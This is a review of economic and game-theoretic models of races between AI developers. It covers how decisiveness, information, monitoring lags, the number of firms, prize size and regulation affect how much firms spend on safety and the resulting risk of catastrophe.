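More decisive races (those with higher *m*) are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. When *m* is close to zero, neither state gains by cutting corners, and both choose complete safety. In the no-information and private cases, risk provably rises with *m* unless the risk is zero. For public information, the only proven result is that a fully decisive race is riskier than one settled by luck. In the simulations, risk rises steeply, then falls slightly once *m* passes 20.

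Their model confirms that states are at least as safe when they know no one's capabilities as when they know only their own. It also corrects the comparison between private and public information, showing that which is more dangerous depends on *m*. In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous only when *m* is above 6. When *m* is lower, the race is less decisive. States that know they are far apart then compete less, and even closely matched states become more careful because a small cut in safety no longer secures victory. Under private information, a weak state cannot see its rival's capability and keeps taking risks.

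The threshold of 6 applies only to that example. The example is also a poor guide to how much harm openness can do, because the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% for the same settings under both private and public information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Public knowledge of the true gap might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik in 1957, everyone could see that the Americans were slightly behind, and they hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it,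 and a country can build many missiles without building them carelessly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (*m*) to be low in new fields and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one or a race is nearly over. Frontier models are mostly improved versions of earlier ones, which suggests a fairly decisive race, but the researchers admit that *m* is difficult to quantify. As with the first-mover advantage, developers' beliefs about decisiveness matter as much as its true value, so the researchers warn against unfounded hype about rapid progress. Their example in 2023 was the excitement over large language models, which looks better founded now.

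### When the loser's system is dangerous too

Both models so far assume that only the winner's system is dangerous. This is unrealistic for frontier developers, who all release powerful systems whether or not they are in the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore extend their model so that overall safety is a weighted average of the two sides' safety choices. The winner's weight, γ, ranges from 1 (only the winner's choice matters) down to one half.

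The risk rises as the loser's share grows. Safety is then partly a public good, because each side's precautions also help its rival if the rival wins. The less capable side is also likely to lose, and it tends to take more risks.

In the no-information case, the extension multiplies the equilibrium safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*), as long as the old and new levels are both below the maximum of 1. If µ is 1.44, enmity (*e*) is 0.9, the race is fully decisive and both sides count equally (γ = 0.5), safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44. The risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%, although neither side has become more capable or more hostile. The 2013 model probably understates the danger if several developers can each cause a disaster.

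### What a single choice leaves out

In these models, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot wait for better safety research, catch up halfway through or respond to what a rival has done. In the 2016 journal version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues make their advice conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models, and some of the results do not persist.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that may deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe, finds that a close race can be safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous, as in the 2013 model. But a capable laggard that strongly fears losing will cut corners on safety for a chance at an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The model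 also shows that making a technology safer does not always reduce the danger. Competitors that were avoiding its riskiest versions may start using them once they are safer, which can cancel or even reverse the benefit.

Timing also affects whether openness helps. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors choose when to act, and verification slows the race during development but makes it less stable in the final "breakout" stage. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that public information is safer early on, when the race is less decisive, and more dangerous near the end.

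In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every date, so each can respond to the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in that setting.

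## Can rivals hold back without an enforcer?

A firm that can change its speed at any time risks less by slowing down, because it can speed up again if its rival doesn't follow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out when this flexibility is enough to restrain two rivals that care only about profit, with no government or contract making either slow down. Amodei's call for pacing prompted the paper.

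### A race against a moving threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that moves at full speed for two units of time and then pauses for one gains two units of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1 that neither firm can change.

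There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster may happen at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the rate of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet, and it stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the risk at once, because the leader's existing systems remain above the threshold until safety catches up. If *g* is 1/2, a firm that is 0.3 above the threshold has to wait 0.6 units of time for the risk to end.

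Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when both race. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. This rate must exceed α − β, or the total discounted profits from an endless race without a disaster would be infinite.

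Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firms' positions:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever pays best against a follower that is racing to catch up. It may slow down immediately, race a little further first, or never slow down.
- Two level firms race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*, with no risk. If they are already slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race.

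Two firms far above the threshold would lose a lot of growth by waiting and would still be in danger for most of the wait, so they prefer to earn what they can while they survive. Pacing is therefore an option only for firms that start early enough.

### Where the two cutoffs lie

The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly as much to a firm as the actual race. If the race is worth *R* for each unit of a firm's starting profits,

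effective hazard = 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β).

The result depends on how this number compares with two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | Do both firms racing form an equilibrium? | Do both firms pacing form an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the case where both firms race with the case where both pace. Profits grow at a rate of α − β if both race and *g*(α − β) if both pace, so racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing, which makes the game a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Either firm can also secure at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does, so a promise to pace would not last.

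The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a leader whose rival will race no matter what. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether the leader races or paces, so β doesn't affect the choice. Racing adds (1 − *g*)α to the growth of the leader's profits. If the hazard is larger than that, a leader at the threshold does better to stay there until its rival catches up, so racing is no longer the best reply to racing.

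Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game. This region has width (1 − *g*)β, so it is wider when firms take more business from each other.

Fudenberg and Koh write in their abstract that only pacing survives at high hazards. Their theorem is slightly weaker. It proves that the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and the racing strategy isn't, so other patterns of behaviour may also be possible.

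### A leader's choice in numbers

In the paper's worked case, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and Fudenberg and Koh set the slope so that the effective hazard is 0.9. The actual hazard starts at zero, passes 0.9 after the firms have raced for about 0.28 units of time, and keeps rising. If two firms race from the threshold, the chance of disaster within one unit of time is about 80%.

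Level firms at the threshold expect 0.4 if they pace and 0.345 if they race, where 1 is a firm's earnings over one unit of time at its starting profits. Racing isn't much worse, despite the 80% risk, because these firms are very impatient. At a discount rate of 3, profit earned one unit of time from now is worth only 5% of the same profit today.

Now suppose one firm is at the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff depends on what the follower does then:

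| Leader's choice | What happens after the follower catches up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race immediately | The follower never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slow down | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Slow down | Both pace | 0.3699 |

While the leader waits, its profits stay flat because its own progress raises them exactly as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. It earns 0.150 during the wait. Discounting reduces the payoff after the wait to 55% of its value, so that payoff adds 0.189 if both firms race and 0.220 if both pace.

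Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5% if the follower never slows, and raises it by about 7% if the follower reciprocates. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm knows the other's strategy. If the leader isn't sure, these payoffs give a trust threshold of about 17%, meaning that slowing down is worthwhile if the leader thinks the chance of reciprocation is higher than that. The threshold is low because the leader has only a small lead to lose.

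### What stops a firm from breaking away

Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends only on the firms' current positions, so nobody punishes past behaviour. If one of two level firms speeds up, it becomes the leader and the other chases it. The firm that sped up gets a temporary lead and some extra risk. Then, if it hasn't gone too far, it does best to let its rival catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh also study a harsher arrangement, known as a grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either one deviates, and then both race for ever. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each firm would earn at least as much from joint pacing as from joint racing at every level of capability they reach. This holds for many profit functions besides the exponential one.

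A threat to race works only if the firm making it would carry it out. When the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)α, the firm would race, because racing is the best reply to a racing rival, and no equilibrium is worse for either firm than joint racing. When the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, the threat is empty, because a leader would rather slow down than risk disaster by racing its rival. But the pacing strategy is still an equilibrium at that level of hazard, so the firms don't need the threat.

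Under a grim trigger, as under the conditional plan in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a firm that mistakes a rival's restraint for defection never returns to cooperating. This mistake can't happen in the main model, where firms see each other's capabilities perfectly. Among real firms, one such mistake would start a race that ends in disaster, after an average of 1.1 units of time if the hazard is a constant 0.9.

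The same threat can also support cooperation that is bad for everyone else. If the hazard is constant and *r* plus the hazard is less than α, two firms can alternate, with one racing above the threshold while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they run a risk that pacing would avoid.

A rival's self-interest gives a firm some protection even without an arrangement. A firm that pauses alone knows that its rival still has a reason to be careful, because the rival would lose its own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh use this to put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every equilibrium, including those in which strategies depend on past behaviour. The proof requires *r* to be above α and safety to advance at more than half of full speed.

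*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), suggests that rivals could slow down without the threat of future racing. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm in their model that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too. Neither firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make such a commitment, because either may speed up at any moment.

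### How long a firm can hide

Developers have internal models that their rivals can't see. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals see a new model only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag *L*, and profits and risk depend only on deployed models.

A firm that breaks away can now race for *L* units of time before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can race in response but can't erase that lead. A longer lag makes breaking away more profitable, so there may be a maximum lag at which pacing can last.

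The formula for this lag requires the hazard to stay below (1 − *g*)α however far the firms go. A hazard that keeps rising, as in the worked case, doesn't qualify, but a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold does. With the other numbers unchanged, breaking away is then worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*).

Secretly racing is worth 0.345 to a firm with no lag, the same as a joint race, and approaches 0.417 as the lag grows. Pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal at a lag of 0.61, and each firm would secretly race if the lag were any longer. A firm that hid its progress for a lag of 0.61 would gain a lead of 0.30, which would keep its profits about 36% higher than if its rival were level.

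The longest lag depends heavily on the hazard:

| Constant hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

Firms that face a high enough hazard don't need to watch each other, since each would pace anyway. At a hazard of 0.6, both firms are still better off if both pace than if both race, but they need to detect a departure from pacing almost seven times as quickly as at 0.9.

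Both firms can therefore gain by agreeing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators, such as METR, which tests frontier models, to follow a developer's research from within. The extension probably understates the value of such monitoring, because it leaves out accidents with unreleased models and the help a hidden model could give a firm's own research.

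Faster detection isn't always better, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can't resume racing once they stop, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. In its main example, endless racing is self-enforcing if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. But if a firm suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop, it may prefer to wait for proof before stopping itself, and it loses little by waiting when detection is quick.

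Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. With an average delay of three units, rational firms can still stop together. With a delay of one unit, both keep racing because each would rather wait for proof. With a delay of half a unit, endless racing is no longer self-enforcing, because a rational rival would respond quickly enough for a firm to gain by stopping first. In this example, shortening the delay can make firms less able to stop only when they put the chance of a rational rival below about 12%, so the result is more a reason to worry about extreme distrust than a reason to oppose monitoring.

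### Why information can both raise and lower the risk

In the 2013 race model, teams are often more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities, while in the 2026 model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder. These findings are compatible because information about capabilities serves a different purpose in each model.

In the 2013 model, teams learn their rank and then choose a safety level once, so nobody can respond to a rival that cuts corners. Firms in the 2026 model choose again at every moment, so each can also learn whether the other has broken away and respond. If they find out soon enough, breaking away isn't worthwhile. Throughout the main 2026 model, the firms also know who is ahead, and this does not stop them from pacing.

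In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might keep their knowledge secret when capability or enmity is high, but added in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach. In a forum post about their own model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that top AI laboratories regularly published results on capabilities while investing significantly in safety, contrary to the 2013 prediction. They explain this by uncertainty about who will win, though the prospect of a rival's response would also explain it.

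The kind of information firms disclose therefore matters as much as the amount. An evaluator could report whether each firm is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing who is ahead. That is enough for a grim trigger to work between two firms that are level, but a leader waiting for a follower also has to know how far behind the follower is. The 2013 warning applies again near the end of a race, when there is no time left to retaliate.

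### How far the assumptions hold

With two firms, it is obvious who broke away and only one rival has to respond, but with five, any one of them could set off a race among all the others. *Racing to Ruin* has an argument for larger groups when everyone sees every stop immediately, but Fudenberg and Koh do not extend the pacing results in the same way. More firms may also weaken restraint for other reasons, as in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

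Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is and how quickly the hazard rises beyond it. In the worked case, a firm that estimated the effective hazard at 0.4 would want to race, while one that estimated it at 0.9 would be willing to pace. Firms with different estimates may therefore be unable to cooperate, even if both are sincere.

Profit-seeking firms may not pace until the hazard is very high. If joint racing would double both firms' profits every year and safety advances at half of full speed, the lower cutoff is an effective hazard of 0.35 a year, or about a 29% chance of disaster within a year. If joint racing would raise profits by only 10% a year, the cutoff falls to a chance of about 5%. The first figure is somewhat artificial, because the model requires profits to keep doubling every year forever, which can't happen. But it suggests that the profit motive does little to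 restrain firms during a boom.

The firms in the model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society, though such concern can also make a distrustful developer hurry. The model counts only disasters that end both firms' profits, so the firms have no reason to prevent an accident that kills many people but leaves both in business.

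The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed may be the most limiting, because frontier developers do much of the safety research themselves. Faster safety progress favours pacing. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if one firm paid for the research behind this faster progress, its rival would benefit too, so the firms would face a public-goods problem that the model leaves out.

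If the hazard rises gradually from zero, however, faster safety research alone can't rule out a race. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing firms move away from the threshold very slowly, so the danger also builds slowly.

Research that raises the threshold faster supports restraint because it lets firms advance further without danger, but research that only reduces the hazard above the threshold can undermine restraint. If *g* is 1/2 and the constant hazard falls from 0.6 to 0.4, it drops below the lower cutoff and pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Two firms that had been pacing at no risk would start racing at a hazard of 0.4.

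## Do more firms or bigger prizes make the race worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* varies the number of firms, which Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model fixes at two. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

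### Racing at a loss

There is also a critical number of firms above which a firm can expect to lose by reaching AGI rather than gain, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains why in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A rival's catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

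A simpler model than theirs can illustrate this. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every firm 900. The firms are equally large, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The winner's system has a 5% risk of disaster if the winner spent everything on safety, rising evenly to 15% if it spent everything on speed. With *n* firms, each spends a share *x* of its resources on speed, where

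(1 − 1/*n*)(0.95 − 0.1*x*) = *x*.

The left side reflects the gain from better odds of a safe victory, and the right side reflects the loss from a more dangerous system.

| Firms | Spent on speed | Risk of disaster | Value of reaching AGI first | Payoff from racing | Payoff from dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 9.5% | 5 | −40 | −86 |
| 3 | 59% | 10.9% | −9 | −69 | −98 |
| 4 | 66% | 11.6% | −16 | −83 | −105 |

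The last column assumes that the remaining firms don't change their behaviour. The critical number of firms here is between two and three. With three firms, even the winner expects to lose by finishing, but a firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize and could still be harmed by a disaster its rivals cause.

If one of two firms makes a binding commitment to spend only 30% on speed, the other's best reply falls from 45% to 38%. The first firm's payoff improves from −40 to −35 and the second's to −25. This agrees with the paper's finding that a credible commitment by one firm can leave all of them better off. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because the rules relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while racing.

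### A disaster that does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region" in which competition makes firms invest despite expecting a loss. The payoffs in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) show how the size of the prize matters. AGI is worth *V* if it works safely, which happens with probability *q*. The follower receives a share *S*, and the leader receives the rest after paying a cost *I*. If AGI fails, both lose *D*.

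A firm prefers leading to following when *V* is above

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*q*),

but leading is profitable only when *V* is above

(*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*q*).

The disaster cost *D* appears only in the second condition, because leader and follower suffer it equally. With a follower's share of 20%, an even chance of safety, a cost of 30 and a disaster cost of 200, firms want to lead once the prize exceeds 100 but expect to profit only above 325. At a prize of 200, the expected payoff is −50 for leading and −80 for following. Doubling the disaster cost raises the profit threshold to 575 but leaves the threshold for leading at 100, so firms have just as much reason to race and all expect a worse outcome.

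A large prize can thus start a losing race that a small one would not. This result depends on the leader and follower facing the same risk. If a firm could reduce the danger by staying back, it would have a reason to do so.

### Two reasons to hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, separates the effect of the prize from that of sharing the danger. In the model, several firms go through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm devotes a constant share of its computing power, which it chooses, to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any firm wipes out the potential gains of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one firm wins a commercial prize, and reaching the end of the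 period early improves a firm's odds.

Delay has value because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime. Gan measures that value as the fall in cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) from one more month of delay. A firm accepts the month only if the fall is at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of firms and *r* the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a head start improves a firm's odds, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's value at the end.

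This hurdle arises because a firm that delays by a month loses *r* through discounting and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* through worse odds of winning the prize. Slowing one firm achieves only one *N*th of the reduction in hazard that slowing all of them would, so the value of the month must be *N* times the firm's loss to justify the delay. A common rule that binds every firm at once has a hurdle of only *r*, because it leaves the odds unchanged and achieves the full reduction in hazard.

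The baseline has three firms, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 7.5% a month, and a prize worth half of the industry's value. A firm one year ahead of both rivals would win 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level. The racing hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting contributes 0.25 points, the hazard that falls on other firms adds 0.5, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5. Racing firms therefore demand 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as they would under a common rule.

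### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The calibration gives these results for three firms:

| | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each firm counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

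The common rule nearly stops research because smaller cuts would delay the finish only slightly. Computing power doubles every six months, so a firm that halves its research share finishes only about four months later. The rule also maximises the firms' joint payoff, which excludes effects on customers and any harm to people outside the industry.

The contest and firms' failure to count all the hazard they add both raise the risk, and the share due to the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each firm first has to count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The two causes reinforce each other, since a firm that counts a third of its hazard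 acts as if every private gain from speed were three times as large.

The size of the prize has a large effect on its own. If the prize falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter, racing firms cut research to about 8% and the risk drops to 49%. If it rises to three quarters, research reaches its 95% maximum and the risk rises to 81%. Halving the contest's sensitivity to a head start has almost the same effect as the smaller prize, and doubling it has almost the same effect as the larger one.

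### Safety without a speed limit

Gan also raises every firm's required safety budget from 5% to 25% of computing power. This lowers the racing risk only to 53.6%, because firms move everything else into research. The same budget under a common rule gives a risk of 4.1%. Firms respond to more productive safety research by speeding up. If it adds 25% more knowledge each month, the risk is 66%, compared with 63% if firms kept to the old speed. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

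One firm's restraint achieves 27% of what a common rule does. When one firm cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Small acts of restraint may get no response. If *N* firms start level, rivals slow down only when the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each firm keeps regardless of who wins. If it is less, they speed up. That multiple is 3 for three firms, which is the baseline ratio, and 8 for four. A single firm's commitment is therefore less promising here than in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, particularly in a crowded industry.

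### If every finding were public

Open source removes both causes of racing in Gan's model, if every firm publishes all its capability findings at once. All firms then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. Each firm's research also brings forward everybody's arrival and raises everybody's hazard in the same proportion, so the firm weighs the two as someone setting a common rule for all firms would. Average research falls to 0.06%, the same level as under coordination.

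These conditions are hard to meet. A delay before publication gives the publisher a head start of the same length, and private research restores the reason to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can use the published findings too. A firm that withholds a discovery gains an advantage over those that publish, so universal openness needs enforcement, just as a speed limit does. The model counts only misalignment as catastrophe, so it omits misuse of published capabilities, which is a common objection to releasing them.

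### Assumed inputs

These risks come from a calibration that Gan calls illustrative, and none of them is an estimate. The 18 months and the 75% are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing firms devote half of their computing power to research, then sets the strength of the contest to match. The calibration therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce this behavior, but it isn't evidence that the contest is that strong.

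If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for less of the gap. Its share is 69% if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average. On average, then, the hazard that each firm imposes on the others accounts for most of the gap. Risk under the common rule is 3.8%, so the rule lowers risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The fit fails for some inputs. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. The same danger is packed into fewer months, so time spent at each dangerous level carries more risk and delay is worth less. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, so the model cannot be fitted to part of that range. The fit also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the shared hazard alone then push firms past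 50%. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than these general estimates suggest, which is reasonable but leaves much room for dispute.

The fit also breaks down if a 12-month pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49% (Gan assumes 40%), or if more than about 79% of the full-speed hazard comes from using powerful systems rather than from training stronger ones. Firms still race in all of these cases. At the baseline contest strength, they race at the 95% maximum when the takeoff would last 9 or 12 months. The more serious disagreement is over whether more time improves safety at all. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow development.

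### Fewer firms as a remedy

In Gan's baseline, two racing firms face a 53% risk, three face 75%, and four or five face 81%. This seems consistent with *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, but the two papers add firms in different ways. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, which is closer to breaking up a company or undoing a merger. Gan gives each new firm its own computing power, which is closer to a startup entering with new money.

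Gan's baseline also assumes that the industry's hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of firms. If each new firm instead adds its own full hazard, every firm may slow down in response. Total risk still rises from one firm to five in his calculations, but he doesn't prove that it must. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, more teams lower the risk in some cases, so adding firms is likely to increase risk but doesn't always do so.

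Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. In her model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, more resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Limiting computing power could therefore make AI development less safe if regulators had already reduced the number of firms.

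One argument against consolidation is that it reduces risk only modestly. Going from three firms to two reduces risk by about a third as much as Gan's common rule does, and by less than a common rule that delays AGI by at most a year. The remaining firms may also compete for a larger prize. With two firms, Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 5.0% a month if the prize stays the same size. If the prize grew to nearly the whole value of the industry, the hurdle would approach 8.0%, almost as high as with three firms. Merging American developers would also leave their Chinese rivals in the race.

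Fewer firms would have more power over everyone else. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) describes a growing worry that a handful of companies will monopolise "intelligence on tap", though it rejects the idea that AI tends naturally towards one supplier. If that is right, a government that wanted fewer developers would have to keep new ones out. Customers would then lose the lower prices and innovation that competition brings, as Dziuda acknowledges. Political power is harder to put in a payoff table. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives stable autocracy a better than even chance on the current path, though this is one writer's guess. None of these race models includes the harm from such an outcome.

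Adding a competitor that puts safety before speed might do more good than removing an existing one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public AI project with this priority can improve outcomes in some environments, partly because private firms respond by becoming more cautious.

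## Can penalties, rewards or customers make safety pay?

A firm that cannot work out its best strategy can still see which rivals are doing well and copy them. Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when many players do this. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used it to model a race for supremacy in an AI market. Later papers added penalties, rewards, voluntary commitments and networks of firms.

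### A race in which firms copy the winners

Two firms race through *W* rounds of development. In each round they divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. A safe firm pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe firm pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. With probability *f*, customers find out that a firm is unsafe, and it earns nothing that round. A firm's payoff for the round is:

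| | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe firm** | *b*/2 − *c* | (1 − *f*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *fb* − *c* |
| **Unsafe firm** | (1 − *f*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *f*²)*b*/2 |

In the paper's main example, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. If customers never find out that a firm is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its safe rival earns 0.6. If they find out half the time, the unsafe firm earns 1.2 and the safe one 1.8.

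The first firm to finish also wins a large prize, *B*, which the two firms share if they finish together. But a firm that always ignores safety has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys all its gains. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 firms, which copy more successful firms by the same rule as in LaCroix and Mohseni's simulation.

### The range where safety is better but doesn't spread

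Suppose the prize is so large that earnings from individual rounds barely matter. Two safe firms share it after *W* rounds, which gives each of them *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe firms finish *s* times as fast, so each expects *s*(1 − *p*) times that amount. An unsafe firm racing a safe one takes the whole prize unless it has a setback. In units of *B*/2*W*, the payoffs are:

| | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
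|---|---|---|
| **Safe firm** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe firm** | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

Both firms do better if both are safe when 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether safety spreads depends on how it does in a mixed population. If half the firms are safe and half are unsafe, a safe firm averages 1/2 and an unsafe one averages 3*s*(1 − *p*)/2. Safety is then the likelier strategy to take over when

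*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. The payoffs also show which of the standard games the firms are playing:

| Risk of a setback | Better for both | What spreads | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Deadlock |
| 33% to 67% | Safe | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Assurance game, trust threshold above one half |
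| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Assurance game, trust threshold below one half |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, firms become safe without regulation. Below it, regulation lowers firms' average payoff by slowing them down when the risk is worth taking.

This argument against regulating low-risk races counts only the developers' payoffs. If a setback did nine times as much harm to the public as to the firm, unsafe development would be better overall only at risks below about 3%. The model also compares payoffs per round, so it treats finishing in two thirds of the time as a 50% gain. If finishing early had no value in itself, safety would be better for both firms at any level of risk, yet unsafe development would still spread at risks up to 67%. The thresholds are a reasonable warning against burdening harmless products,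 but they don't show that a 30% risk is acceptable.

Adding firms widens the range in which regulation is needed. With five firms, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe firm can take the prize from all the safe ones. Neither threshold changes if a setback also harms rivals, because a safe firm that has lost the race has almost no payoff left for the setback to reduce.

Copying a rival's last move doesn't help either, although this can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The unsafe firm gains its lead in the first round, and a rival that then matches its speed never catches up. The thresholds stay the same even if customers abandon an unsafe firm for many rounds, because the firm can still win the prize.

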